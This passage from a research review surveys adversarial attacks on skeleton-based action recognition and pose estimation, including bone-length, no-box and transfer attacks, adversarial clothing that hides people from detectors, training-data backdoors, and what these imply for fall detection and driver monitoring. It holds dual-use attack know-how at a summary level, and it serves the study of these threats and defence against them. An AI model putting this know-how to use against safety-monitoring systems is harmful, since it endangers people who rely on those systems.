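In the strictest study, participants saw the original next to a second clip and had to say whether the second had been altered. They noticed no difference in 82% of the trials with attacked motions. To screen out guessing, the researchers included pairs of identical clips and excluded anyone who got fewer than 80% of them right.

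A follow-up on HDM05 suggests that the 82% depends heavily on which recogniser is attacked. The researchers tuned CIASA to succeed about as often as SMART and repeated the side-by-side test with 30 motions from each.

| Recogniser under attack | SMART: no difference noticed | CIASA: no difference noticed |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 90% | 90% |
| 2s-AGCN | 81% | 49% |
| HRNN | 42% | 32% |

SMART's changes are much harder to spot than CIASA's on 2s-AGCN, a graph network that also uses bone direction, but no harder on ST-GCN. On HRNN, an older recurrent network, participants noticed most of the changes from either attack. The HDM05 result in the main study (80.83%) is the same as the 2s-AGCN result here, so the main study probably used attacks on that recogniser.

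The studies left out NTU and Kinetics because the original skeletons in those datasets jitter so much that participants couldn't identify the perturbations. The evidence on what people notice therefore comes from clean motion capture. Skeletons from ordinary cameras and depth sensors are probably easier to alter unnoticed, since viewers expect them to jitter.

Chang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks leave noise-like traces that degrade the motion. They attribute this to a gap between the empirical risk, the average loss on the available motions, and the true risk, the expected loss over all human motions. Their attack works with the distribution of motions and adds no noise-like perturbation. On two datasets, they report better success rates and motion quality than earlier attacks, measuring quality with a new metric meant to agree with human judgements of naturalness.

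However, a perturbed motion can look natural and still differ from the original. Wang and colleagues raised this objection to CIASA, whose second network can keep skeletons plausible without keeping them close to the originals. Asking viewers to name the activity would show whether a quality-preserving attack has fooled only the recogniser or has produced a convincing example of another activity.

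### Changing only the bone lengths

Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, took the opposite approach to CIASA and SMART. They left the direction of every bone as it was and changed only its length, by the same factor in every frame. If $\beta_{ij}$ is the factor for the bone from joint $i$ to joint $j$, the new position of joint $j$ is

$$\tilde q_j(t)=\tilde q_i(t)+\beta_{ij}\,\big(q_j(t)-q_i(t)\big).$$

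The attacker can choose only 24 bone-length factors for an NTU sequence and 30 for an HDM05 sequence, however long the sequence is. Each factor must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so an ε of 0.1 allows each bone to grow or shrink by up to 10%. The search takes up to 50 gradient sign steps.

On HDM05, the attack fooled ST-GCN on more than 70% of the sequences at ε = 0.1 and more than 90% at ε = 0.2, the highest rates in the study. On NTU, the rates at the same ε values were just over 10% and 20%. The rate did not pass 50% until ε reached 0.5, which allows a bone to shrink to half its length.

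HDM05 has only five performers, and Tanaka and colleagues split the sequences at random, so the same people probably appear in the training and test sets. ST-GCN may have learned to rely on the proportions of five particular bodies. NTU has 40 people, and its recognisers resisted the attack much better. Tanaka and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that they trained ST-GCN without randomly rotated skeletons. Adding rotations lowered the success rate on HDM05 by about 20 points at ε = 0.1, but the attack still succeeded on about half of the sequences, so both explanations could be partly right. (Training on skeletons with adversarial bone lengths also helps.)

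The legs were the most vulnerable part. Changing only the legs by up to 10% fooled ST-GCN on 34% of the HDM05 sequences, compared with 13% for the torso and less than 3% for the head, wrists, hands or feet. According to the paper, this is because changing a bone near the base of the spine moves everything beyond it, and a long bone changes by more centimetres for the same percentage. SMART had instead concentrated on fast-moving joints, so a recogniser's weak points depend on what the attacker can change. Similarly, the order of vulnerable joints in pose estimation differed between targeted and untargeted attacks.

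The attack normally stops as soon as ST-GCN predicts a wrong label, when its average confidence in that label is only about 50%. Running all 50 steps raises the confidence to between 75% and 83% but makes the perturbation easier to see.

### Attacks without the recogniser's weights

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, classify attacks on skeletons by what the attacker needs.

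| Setting | Model weights | Queries to the recogniser | Training data | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Black-box with queries | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Black-box by transfer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard no-box | No | No | No | No |

BASAR (Diao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) was the first black-box attack on skeleton recognisers and belongs in the second row. Lu and colleagues describe it as using the recogniser's outputs to guide a search for adversarial examples among natural-looking motions. They object that such attacks can take tens of thousands of queries, which is slow and likely to raise suspicion. An attacker can submit that many edited files but can't perform a movement that many times in front of a camera.

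Their own attack needs only a collection of unlabelled motions. It works as follows:

1. The attacker trains an encoder to give similar codes to altered versions of the same clip, for example at another speed or from another viewpoint, and different codes to different clips.
2. The attacker groups the codes into 120 clusters and ignores the ten closest to the clip under attack. The centres of the others stand in for other activities.
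3. The attacker perturbs the clip so that its code moves away from the original code and towards those centres.

The attack also corrects the gradient for the way one frame leads to the next. In its simpler form, the corrected gradient for frame $t-1$ is

$$\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial S_{t-1}}\right)_{d1}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial S_{t-1}}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial S_t}\,A_t,$$

where $J$ is the attacker's loss, $S_t$ the skeleton in frame $t$, and $A_t$ describes how much frame $t$ changes when frame $t-1$ does, as estimated from the clip itself. An ordinary gradient treats every frame as independent. A second-order version also takes account of acceleration and worked best.

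The table compares this version with a transfer attack whose source network was trained on labelled data. Each figure is the share of NTU sequences whose label changed at ε = 0.01.

| Recogniser | No-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| SGN | 38.8% | 26.0% |
| AS-GCN | 17.8% | 20.9% |
| MS-G3D | 14.1% | 35.2% |
| ST-GCN | 11.6% | 12.9% |

These rates are notable for an attacker who knows so little, but far below the near-certain success of white-box attacks. The comparison has no random-noise baseline, which matters most for the lowest rates. The encoder also shares its basic design with one of the other victims, a single-stream version of 2s-AGCN, which may help explain why 37% of that victim's labels changed.

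The no-box perturbations are also much more conspicuous. Lu and colleagues measure visibility by adding up the deviations in joint position, bone length and acceleration. At ε = 0.01, the no-box attack scores 91, while SMART with the same gradient correction scores between 1.5 and 3.0 on three recognisers. SMART stops as soon as it has fooled the recogniser, but the no-box attacker can't tell when that has happened, so it runs all 400 steps.

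### Transfer between skeleton recognisers

Results on transfer vary enormously, even for the same pair of recognisers:

| Source and target | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN to 2s-AGCN | CIASA | 88.4% |
| ST-GCN to 2s-AGCN | SMART, as run by Lu and colleagues | 2.2% |
| 2s-AGCN to AS-GCN | SMART | 98.1% |
| 2s-AGCN to SGN | SMART | 97.8% |
| 2s-AGCN to MS-G3D | SMART | 3.1% |
| 2s-AGCN to MS-G3D | SMART, as run by Lu and colleagues | 2.6% |
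| DGNN to AS-GCN | SMART | 7.2% |

CIASA's pseudocode runs for a fixed number of iterations, and early stopping could explain the difference between the first two rows, because a perturbation that only just fools its source network is less likely to fool a different one. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because SMART transferred almost perfectly from 2s-AGCN to AS-GCN and SGN in experiments by Wang and colleagues. They suggest that the boundaries between activities lie in similar places in some networks but not in others.

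The two groups' SMART results agree for transfer from 2s-AGCN to MS-G3D, the only pairing in the table that both tested with that attack. Part of the apparent conflict between a transfer rate of 98% in one paper and 2% or 3% in the other therefore comes from the choice of recognisers. An attacker who doesn't know which network a system uses could get either a high or a low transfer rate.

### Could a person perform the perturbation?

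Zheng and colleagues set out to produce movements that a person could copy. They limited changes to 1–3% in each bone's length, about 6–12° in each joint angle, and about 10% in each joint's speed. The attack penalizes motion that breaks these limits and keeps raising the penalty for any limit still broken.

With medium penalties, the attack produced a wrong label every time on 2s-AGCN and on HCN, a convolutional recogniser. Joint angles changed by about 5° on average and bone lengths by less than 2%. Forcing a chosen label, such as drinking water for a kick, was harder, and on HCN it took changes of about 9° in joint angles and 3% in bone lengths. Under the strictest penalties, the attack produced the chosen label only 22% to 27% of the time, but it could still produce some wrong label more than 92% of the time.

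A 5° change at the shoulder moves a wrist 55 cm away by about 5 cm. People can easily make movements of that size, but their arms probably vary by about as much each time they kick or wave. The attack computes its perturbation for one recording, and the attacker's next performance will differ from that recording by about as much as the perturbation. An attacker would need a change that works across many performances of the same action, and none of these attacks is designed to find one.

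The performer would also have to be precise. As with transfer between pose estimators, getting the direction right in only 60% of the coordinates would achieve about a fifth of the intended effect. To make up for this, the performer would have to move five times as far, which viewers would be more likely to notice. Tanaka and colleagues call it almost infeasible for a person to perform perturbations of all the joints, because doing so requires perfect coordination throughout the movement.

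Measurement error also hinders these attacks, though random error matters less than its size suggests. The 3D pose estimator that Shah and colleagues tested was off by 6 cm on average, several times the 4 to 12 mm that CIASA probably needed on NTU. But random errors partly cancel over thousands of coordinates, so they don't necessarily erase a perturbation that pushes consistently in one direction. Systematic errors, such as smoothing away small movements, could remove it entirely. In CIASA's rendered videos, the attack lowered accuracy by only 14 points, even though computer graphics copied the perturbed movement exactly and the feet could move much farther.

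Tanaka and colleagues consider their bone-length attack more realistic because it doesn't require the attacker to move differently. They suggest covering parts of the body with clothes or attaching a false extension to an arm. At ε = 0.1, a 40 cm thigh would have to look up to 4 cm longer or shorter, which is within the normal variation among adults. But the attacker would have to make many bones appear to be specific lengths at once, and baggy trousers might not change the pose estimator's output as intended. The high success rates also come from motion-capture data. On NTU, where a depth sensor measured the skeletons, a 10% change fooled ST-GCN on little more than a tenth of the sequences.

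A direct test would be fairly simple. Volunteers could practise a movement by copying an animated skeleton, with half copying the original and half the perturbed version, without knowing which they had. If the recogniser mislabelled the second group much more often, attacks that people physically perform would be a practical concern.

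## How do these attacks compare with attacks on other vision systems?

In 2019, Shah and colleagues argued that pose estimators are harder to fool than image classifiers or semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel. The claim is hard to test because each task has its own kind of output and way of counting errors.

### What the attacker has to change

| Task | Output | Aim of an untargeted attack |
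|---|---|---|
| Classification | One label per image | Make any other label score highest |
| Semantic segmentation | One label per pixel | Change the labels of many pixels |
| Detection | Boxes with labels and scores | Remove, add or displace boxes |
| Tracking | One box per frame | Make the box leave the object |
| Human pose | Coordinates of each joint | Move joints beyond the tolerance |

A heatmap model is close to a set of classifiers, since an hourglass network picks one of 4,096 cells for each of 16 joints. But small errors don't count under PCKh, so a pose estimator that picks the cell next to the right one still gets full credit, whereas a classifier that confuses two breeds of dog is marked wrong.

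PCKh also gives partial credit. Suppose an attack displaces 30% of the joints at random on images where all 16 were correct. PCKh falls to 70, but only 0.7¹⁶ of the images, or about 0.3%, still have a fully correct skeleton. Real errors cluster in difficult images, so the true share would be higher. A classifier with 70% accuracy gets 70% of its images right, so a score of 70 corresponds to very different amounts of damage in the two tasks.

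The body also links the joints, so an attack that moves a wrist but leaves the elbow in place may make the forearm impossibly long, which a simple check could detect. Segmentation outputs have no bone lengths to check. Cisse and colleagues made a segmentation network's labels for a photograph form the shape of a minion, a cartoon character, whereas a pose estimator can only return an arrangement of its fixed set of joints.

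### Are pose estimators harder to fool?

Shah and colleagues report that a single gradient step cut pose accuracy by about 30%, compared with about 80% for segmentation. Attacks also often needed up to 100 iterations to make pose estimators fail completely, while about ten are supposed to be enough for the other tasks.

The segmentation figure comes from *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017), which measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Shah and colleagues don't say which networks or which ε the 80% refers to, and it doesn't fit every network. In a single-step attack at ε = 8, the DeepLab v2 network lost 62% of its IoU, and a version that processes the image at three sizes lost only 47%.

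The dataset also matters. At ε = 32, a single-step attack left the segmentation network PSPNet with 27.9% of its clean IoU on Pascal VOC, a set of internet photographs, but only 2.5% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Arnab and colleagues suggest that the training data affects how vulnerable networks are to single-step attacks. Differences in robustness between pose and segmentation networks could therefore come partly from their datasets.

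The next table compares the two studies at ε = 8. Each figure is the share of the clean score that remains under attack.

| System | Measure | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, DeepLab v2 at one size | IoU | 37.7% | 15.5% |
| Segmentation, DeepLab v2 at three sizes | IoU | 53.1% | 21.5% |
| Pose, single person | PCKh | up to about 75% | about 7–22% |
| Pose, several people (HigherHRNet) | Average precision | 52.0% | 0.7% |

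Single-person pose estimators have a clear advantage after one attack step, but it disappears after ten. HigherHRNet, the bottom-up system for images with several people, keeps more of its score after one step than DeepLab v2 run at one size, and about as much as DeepLab v2 run at three sizes, but it loses nearly all of its score after ten steps. Shah and colleagues conclude that multi-person systems are more vulnerable than single-person ones because an attacker can disrupt both the detection of people and the location of their joints.

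The ten-step figures aren't perfectly comparable. Arnab and colleagues pushed the prediction for each pixel towards its least likely label, whereas the pose attacks were untargeted, which is usually easier. Shah and colleagues also tuned the step size for pose, while Arnab and colleagues used a fixed step of one brightness level. Some of the segmentation networks might have done worse under a better-tuned attack.

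Even so, the table undermines the argument from iteration counts, because the segmentation networks also kept a substantial part of their accuracy after ten steps. Arnab and colleagues chose ten steps using a rule that Kurakin and colleagues had used for an image classifier, and ran no hundred-step attack at ε = 8, so their results don't show how many steps complete failure would take.

### Different measures and different losses

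Shah and colleagues acknowledge that PCKh is more lenient than IoU. For example, a standing person might be 100 pixels wide in the image and have a head size of 60 pixels. If an attack shifts the whole prediction sideways by 25 pixels, every joint stays within the tolerance of 30 pixels, half the head size, and PCKh doesn't change. If a segmentation mask that matched the same person exactly were shifted by the same distance, it would overlap the true mask over 75 pixels of a combined width of 125, and IoU would fall from 1 to 0.6.

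The attacks also use different losses. Segmentation networks train on a separate classification loss at each pixel, while most pose estimators train on the squared error of their heatmaps. As explained earlier, the squared error gives a single-step attack a poor starting direction. DeepPose, which has no heatmaps, did much worse than heatmap models under single-step attacks. At least part of pose estimators' apparent robustness to these attacks therefore comes from the heatmap loss. A single-step comparison using a loss closer to PCKh would show how much.

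Another explanation, from Shah and colleagues, is that hourglass networks repeatedly shrink and enlarge the image and so process it at several scales. Arnab and colleagues did find that combining several image sizes makes a network harder to attack, because a perturbation computed at one size is less effective at another. DeepLab v2 kept 93.6% of its IoU on full-size images when the perturbation was computed at half size. But DeepLab v2 receives three separately resized copies of the image, whereas an hourglass network receives one copy and resizes its own internal features. A perturbation against an hourglass network therefore never has to work at more than one image size, so the benefit may not carry over.

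Transfer between networks gives little support to the claim either. Single-step perturbations computed on DeepLab v2 at full size reduced three other segmentation networks to between 64% and 67% of their clean IoU. The universal perturbations described earlier caused almost the same loss in pose estimators they were not computed on, reducing accuracy by a third on average, although they had twice the ε and were not made for a particular image.

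Pose estimators seem to resist a single gradient step better, at least when the image shows one person and the model produces heatmaps. The evidence doesn't show that they are hard to fool in general.

### The same method on pose and segmentation

Cisse and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they used their Houdini loss to attack both pose estimation and segmentation. For segmentation, they attacked Dilation10, a network trained on street scenes, using the Cityscapes validation images. They scored its output by mean IoU, the average IoU across classes such as road, car and pedestrian.

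The table gives the typical change per pixel, on the same scale as the earlier pose results. "Halfway" means a PCKh of 50 for pose and half the mean IoU for segmentation. "End" means the attack had converged or reached 300 iterations.

| Houdini attack | Pose, halfway | Segmentation, halfway | Pose, end | Segmentation, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0048 | 0.0095 |
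| Targeted | 0.0049 | 0.0054 | 0.0079 | 0.0392 |

Halving the segmentation score took a perturbation about 30% smaller than halving the pose score, which agrees with the claim by Shah and colleagues. Segmentation needed the larger perturbation in every other pair of columns. The gap was largest at the end of the targeted attacks, where the perturbation for segmentation was five times as large.

Segmentation may be easy to damage at first because mean IoU gives every class equal weight, however few pixels it covers. An attacker can therefore lower the score a lot by ruining a few small objects, such as traffic signs. But a full targeted attack on segmentation must produce a chosen label at each of the roughly two million pixels in a Cityscapes image, while one on pose estimation needs only 16 peaks in the right places.

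The final perturbations are harder to compare than the halfway ones because an attack that runs longer usually changes the image more. The images also differ in size and content. Still, when the method is the same, neither task is consistently harder to attack.

Houdini's advantage over the training loss wasn't consistently larger for one task. Halfway through the targeted attacks, its perturbation for segmentation was 27% smaller than the training loss's (0.0054 against 0.0074), but for pose it was only 2% smaller. By the end of the untargeted attacks, it was 48% smaller for pose and 19% smaller for segmentation.

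### Tracking attacks and box overlap

An object tracker receives a box around an object in the first frame of a video and has to follow that object through the rest. Jia and colleagues designed the IoU Attack for this task. It searches for noise in much the same way as the OKS Attack that Mroczek and Kepski derived from it, but it compares boxes instead of skeletons and tries to lower their IoU. On 60 test videos from the VOT2019 tracking benchmark, three trackers lost their objects much more often under attack than under random noise of the same strength:

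| Tracker | Losses, clean | Losses, random noise | Losses, IoU Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 94 | 145 | 314 |
| DiMP | 55 | 74 | 127 |
| LTMU | 182 | 214 | 293 |

Random noise alone accounts for 23% to 29% of the extra losses. In the pose experiment by Mroczek and Kepski, it accounts for 33% of the drop in OKS with ResNet-50 and 20% with MobileNetV2. Searching for a harmful direction therefore contributes a similar share of the damage in both tasks, although the measures and noise limits differ.

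Errors in object tracking can continue after the perturbation stops. Trackers usually look for the object near its previous position, so a single bad frame can make them search the wrong part of the next one. The benchmark shows only part of this effect because it resets the tracker to the correct box whenever the tracker loses the object completely. If a pose estimator processes each frame separately, its skeleton can recover as soon as the perturbation stops.

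Box overlap is a poor guide to posture. Suppose an attack swaps the left and right limbs of a standing person with 13 keypoints. The box around the skeleton stays the same, so its IoU is 1. If the swap moves every keypoint except the head far enough to reduce their OKS terms to about zero, OKS is only 1/13, or about 0.08.

In the second case, the attack moves one wrist far out to the side, which doubles the width of the box. IoU falls to 0.5, but 12 of the 13 joints are still correct and OKS is about 0.92. An attacker guided by box overlap would prefer this perturbation, even though it leaves the skeleton almost intact.

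This is a good reason for Mroczek and Kepski to use OKS, but their baseline is random noise, so they don't measure how much OKS improves on box overlap. The improvement might be small for top-down systems, because more than half of the OKS drop in their experiment came through the person detector, which an attack on boxes would also disturb.

### Camera pose and object pose are different problems

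"Pose estimation" in a paper's title can refer to the pose of a person, a camera or a rigid object. The pose of a camera or a rigid object, such as a box on a conveyor belt, is its position and orientation, which take three numbers each. A human body can bend at every joint, so describing its pose takes many more numbers.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*, attacked systems that estimate camera positions from several photographs of an object. These systems rely heavily on the background. The researchers placed each object on a printed disc made of 12 identical wedges. The disc looks much the same from many directions, so a model may estimate that all the photographs were taken from one direction.

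One version of the disc was made from an ordinary desktop texture. The other was optimised with gradients from the model DUSt3R to maximise the similarity between the camera directions that the model estimates from different views. For the physical test, five cameras photographed 24 objects. The table shows the share of camera pairs whose relative rotation each model estimated to within 15°.

| Model | Ordinary desktop texture | Symmetric disc, not optimised | Symmetric disc, optimised |
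|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| MASt3R | 99% | 45% | 6% |
| Ray Diffusion | 79% | 29% | 6% |
| Ray Regression | 79% | 27% | 10% |
| PoseDiffusion | 64% | 19% | 14% |
| RelPose++ | 57% | 30% | 20% |

The optimised disc also worked on the five models that weren't used to design it. But the symmetry alone caused 58% to 90% of the damage, depending on the model. In a simulated test on DUSt3R, an optimised background without the symmetry left 59% of the pairs correct, compared with 46% for an unoptimised symmetric disc.

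Much of the effect therefore comes from real ambiguity in the scene, because a symmetric background gives less information about the viewpoint. The disc is also plainly visible and is not limited to small pixel changes, unlike the perturbations in most attacks on human pose estimation.

Ding and colleagues' attack made the outputs for different views agree with one another, rather than pushing each output towards a chosen wrong answer or away from the truth. Continuous outputs make this aim possible. A comparable attack on human pose estimation might make a moving person's skeleton look the same in every frame, so that an activity recogniser classifies the person as standing still.

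### When gradients do worse than guessing

The attack in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) rotates the view of an aircraft's camera during landing rather than changing individual pixels. Some tests also change the contrast. A YOLOv8-Pose network finds the four corners of the runway, and a geometric solver works out the aircraft's position from them. The network belongs to the same family as the YOLOv8n-pose model for people, but its keypoints here are the runway corners.

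Theau and Ducoffe compared three ways to find the most harmful rotation and contrast on 100 images. The first followed the gradient, the second tried random values, and the third, GeoRobust, divided the range of values into regions and kept subdividing the most promising ones. The gradient method did no better than random search for rotation alone and worse when contrast could change too. With rotations of up to 10° and moderate contrast changes, its median position error levelled off at about 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds.

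Gradients may still be useful against pose estimators. Their great advantage over random noise is that they coordinate changes to many thousands of pixel values, but here the attacker controls only one or two numbers, so random guesses can cover most of the possibilities. Theau and Ducoffe also cite earlier work that found the same weakness when attackers used gradients to choose image rotations that fool classifiers, so the pose estimator's continuous output is unlikely to be the main cause.

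The harm from a keypoint error depends on the system that uses the keypoints. The solver's median position error was about 70 metres when it was given the true runway corners, and about 200 metres when it used the corners predicted by the network, even without an attack. An activity recogniser, by contrast, can often still identify the activity when a wrist is misplaced.

Theau and Ducoffe count a landing estimate as a failure when it is more than 1,000 metres off. With a stricter limit, more of the same errors would count as failures. Researchers studying human pose also have to choose a limit when they turn a distance into a success rate.

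### Comparing results without a common test

Theau and Ducoffe describe AutoAttack as the standard test of a classifier's robustness to small pixel changes. It combines several attacks, so a model can't look robust just because one of them works badly. For their landing system, Theau and Ducoffe could use only its gradient attack. They left out one component because it adds local patches, which don't resemble camera motion, and another because it looks for the boundary between two labels, which doesn't exist when the output is a continuous position.

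Human pose estimation lies somewhere in between. An attacker can change pixels freely, so gradient and patch attacks both apply. PCKh sets a kind of boundary for each joint, half a head size from the true position, but one joint crossing it is weak evidence that the whole posture is wrong.

The pose studies discussed here don't share a test of this kind. They use different attacks, perturbation budgets, images and scores, which can greatly change the results, as the two conflicting findings for HigherHRNet showed. PoseBench runs the same test on many pose estimators, but only with natural disturbances such as blur. Video recognisers already have a shared set of attacks in VCR-Bench.

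A similar benchmark for pose could use a fixed set of images and ε values, run each gradient attack for at least 100 iterations, and include a loss such as Houdini that is based on the scoring rule. It could also report the share of images in which every joint is correct, which would be easier to compare with a classifier's accuracy.

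## What do the results imply for systems that monitor people for safety?

A monitoring system can use an estimated skeleton to help decide whether to call for help, warn a driver, stop a robot arm or alert a guard. There are three levels of evidence on how easily someone could make such a system fail: attacks that change a digital file, attacks that still work when a real camera films the scene, and incidents in systems that people rely on. Nearly all the results so far are at the first level. There is plenty of evidence on attacks that fool person detectors through a real camera, but very little on attacks that affect posture. There seems to be no public report of anyone using an adversarial perturbation against a pose-based monitoring system that people rely on.

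### Person detectors in front of a real camera

Most physical attacks on person detectors use patterned clothing, and they work less well on camera than in digital tests. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), a printed shirt hid its wearer from the Faster R-CNN detector in 61% of digital tests but only 47% of filmed frames. An earlier pattern, printed on a shirt for comparison, succeeded in 18% of filmed frames against another detector, YOLOv2. Digital success also predicted physical success poorly. Another version of the new shirt did best against YOLOv2 in digital tests, at 82%, but fell to 51% when filmed, below the first version's 57%.

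Newer patterns hide people from detectors better. For *AdvSerial* (2026), researchers filmed ten videos of people standing, turning, swinging their arms, walking, running and sneaking. The detector found people in ordinary clothes nearly 100% of the time, but found people in the patterned clothes only 29% to 36% of the time while they moved. However, the researchers had optimised the pattern against this detector.

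At these rates, a detector running at 25 frames per second would still find the wearer in seven to nine frames every second, which is enough for a system that only has to notice that somebody is in the room. An activity recogniser that depends on the same detector would do worse, because about two thirds of its skeleton sequence would be missing.

An attack's success also depends on the wearer's posture. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that an attack on thermal cameras worked better when people stood than when they sat. Lifting or spreading the arms lowered the success rate by 2% to 8%, and crossing them lowered it by 20% to 21%. *UV-Attack* (2025) addresses this weakness with clothing meant to work in postures the attacker hasn't prepared for. Neither the thermal test nor the *AdvSerial* videos included a person lying on the floor, which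 is the most important posture for fall detection.

### No physical attack on human posture so far

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 94 physical attacks on 12 vision tasks, including person detection with ordinary and infrared cameras but not human pose estimation. No later study seems to have shown a physical attack that changes a person's estimated posture. The printed disc that Ding and colleagues tested changed estimates of the camera's pose, rather than a person's, from real photographs.

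Patterned clothing could still remove a skeleton from a top-down system's output by hiding the person from its detector. The detector was also the main weak point in the digital attack by Mroczek and Kepski. But nobody appears to have measured what a pose estimator outputs for someone wearing such clothes.

The closest physical result concerns the activity label. In *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can tamper with a small share of a recogniser's training data. The tampered sequences train the recogniser to give a chosen label, such as "drink water", whenever a person adds a particular movement to whatever else they are doing. This is called a backdoor, and the movement is its trigger. The recogniser's accuracy on ordinary sequences hardly changes, so routine testing would not reveal the backdoor.

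The researchers then recorded real people with a Kinect depth camera. The table shows how often the trigger produced the chosen label across three recognisers and three datasets when 2% of the training data was tampered with.

| Trigger movement | Edited skeleton files | People recorded by the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Nodding | 89–99.5% | 50–80% |
| Bending sideways | 90–99.8% | 86–95% |
| Crossing the hands in front | 90–99.9% | 82–93% |

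Nodding loses the most, probably because it moves only the head and sensor noise can hide it. When 1% of the data was tampered with, nodding worked only 25% to 50% of the time.

Unlike the perturbed movements described earlier, these triggers don't require the performer to coordinate every joint precisely. Zheng and colleagues varied the timing and size of each movement in the training data so that an approximate performance would be enough. The sensor still recorded people's actual movements, so this physical attack changed only the label the recogniser gave them. It works only if the attacker has first tampered with the training data.

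A backdoor can also make a person disappear from a pose estimator's output. In *Invisibility Cloak*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained estimators on tampered data so that a small patch in the image makes all the predicted joints collapse to one point or leaves the heatmaps empty. They tested this on image datasets, without a camera.

A fall detector fails if an attack makes it report a fallen person as standing. An empty output might even be safer than a wrong skeleton, since the system could treat the sudden loss of a person as a reason to check. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on pose estimators are a limited threat because a wrong skeleton still shows that a person is there. This is a fair point about their main example, a self-driving car that has to notice a pedestrian, but it doesn't hold for fall detectors.

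### What a real attack has to survive

Most of the pixel attacks in the earlier sections altered the whole image. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that an attacker in a physical scene can't change the sky or other background and has to alter the object itself. Printers then shift the colours, and cameras add noise. A perturbation of a few brightness levels is unlikely to survive both, so physical patterns are usually bold and easy to see.

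| Obstacle | Effect on the attack | Filmed tests on person detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and posture | Cloth folds, and arms cover the pattern | Tested; crossed arms cost about a fifth |
| Viewing angle | The pattern turns away from the camera | Tested; success can collapse |
| Video compression | Fine detail disappears | No separate measurement known |
| Several cameras | The pattern has to work in every view at once | No test known |
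| Smoothing over time | A few wrong frames have little effect | No test known; studies count frames |

*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* says that earlier patterns may become catastrophically less effective as the viewing angle changes. Its own repeating pattern covers whole garments and fooled detectors from several directions. A second camera is therefore less of a safeguard than it sounds, because both cameras may see the same pattern.

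Smoothing over time can help the attacker or the defender, depending on the rule. Suppose a fall detector raises an alarm when every frame in a ten-second window, 250 frames in all, shows a person lying down. An attacker would have to control all 250 frames to cause a false alarm, but could prevent a real one by making a single frame every ten seconds show the person standing. If the rule instead requires 80% of the frames to show the person lying down, the attacker has to change more than 50 of the 250 to prevent the alarm. A rule that tolerates gaps is therefore much harder to defeat, though it causes a few more false alarms.

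### Fall detection

*ElderFallGuard* (2025) combines pose estimation with a rule about how the posture develops over time, and sends an alert through the messaging app Telegram. Other designs deal with the shortage of real falls to learn from. *SSHFD* (2020) trains on synthetic falls and allows for hidden joints. Khan, Nogas and Mihailidis (2019), in *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Learning for Detecting Unseen Falls*, train only on normal activities and treat a fall as an anomaly. (Here "adversarial" refers to a training method in which two networks compete, and has nothing to do with attacks.)

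These designs could fail in different ways. An attack that scrambles a skeleton would probably look like an anomaly, so a skeleton-based version of the detector by Khan and colleagues would tend to raise a false alarm. A classifier trained to recognise falls could miss a fall just as easily as raise a false alarm.

A missed fall can leave an injured person without help, and falls sometimes cause lasting impairment or death. A single false alarm does less harm, but false alarms accumulate. In Italy, an estimated 28.6% of people aged 65 and over fell in 2002, and 43% of those fell more than once. At that rate, a hundred residents would have at least 41 falls a year. If each resident's detector gave one false alarm a month, carers would receive 1,200 false alarms a year, or up to 29 for every real fall, and might start to ignore the alarms.

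The people with access to the camera are mostly residents, relatives and carers. A resident may dislike being watched, and a neglectful carer may want fewer recorded falls. Either could unplug or cover the camera, which takes no knowledge of neural networks. An adversarial attack would make more sense for an outsider who has broken into the video stream and wants the system to look as if it still works. Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of a pose-based fall detector.

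### Driver monitoring

In a car, posture is one signal among several. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), systems that detect distraction often rely on where the driver looks, and systems that detect drowsiness use frequent blinking, closed eyes, yawning and nodding. Body posture is more useful for recognising activities such as texting or reaching behind the seat. *PoseViNet* (2023) feeds the driver's posture into an image transformer and reaches 90.9% accuracy on drivers who weren't in its training data. In *Towards Infusing Auxiliary Knowledge for Distracted Driver Detection*, Balappanawar, Chamoli and colleagues (2024) improved accuracy by 13.64% over images alone by adding posture and the relations between objects in the scene. An attack that changes only the joint positions would leave the other signals intact.

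A missed alarm lets a distracted driver carry on. This is more serious in a partly automated car, where, as *Real-Time Driver Monitoring Systems through Modality and View Analysis* (2022) explains, the system has to judge whether the driver is ready to take over. A false alarm is usually an annoyance, but drivers who get many may start to ignore the warnings.

The driver has the clearest motive to fool a driver-monitoring system, especially if an employer uses it to score them. They sit directly in front of the camera, but they can also just look attentive when it matters. An outsider would need access to the car's software.

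Researchers have also studied attacks on the other camera, which faces the road. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated such attacks and found that timely intervention by the driver and by automatic safety mechanisms was important in preventing accidents. An attack on the road camera would therefore be more dangerous if the driver monitor had also failed. No adversarial test of a pose-based driver monitor seems to exist.

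### Robots working beside people

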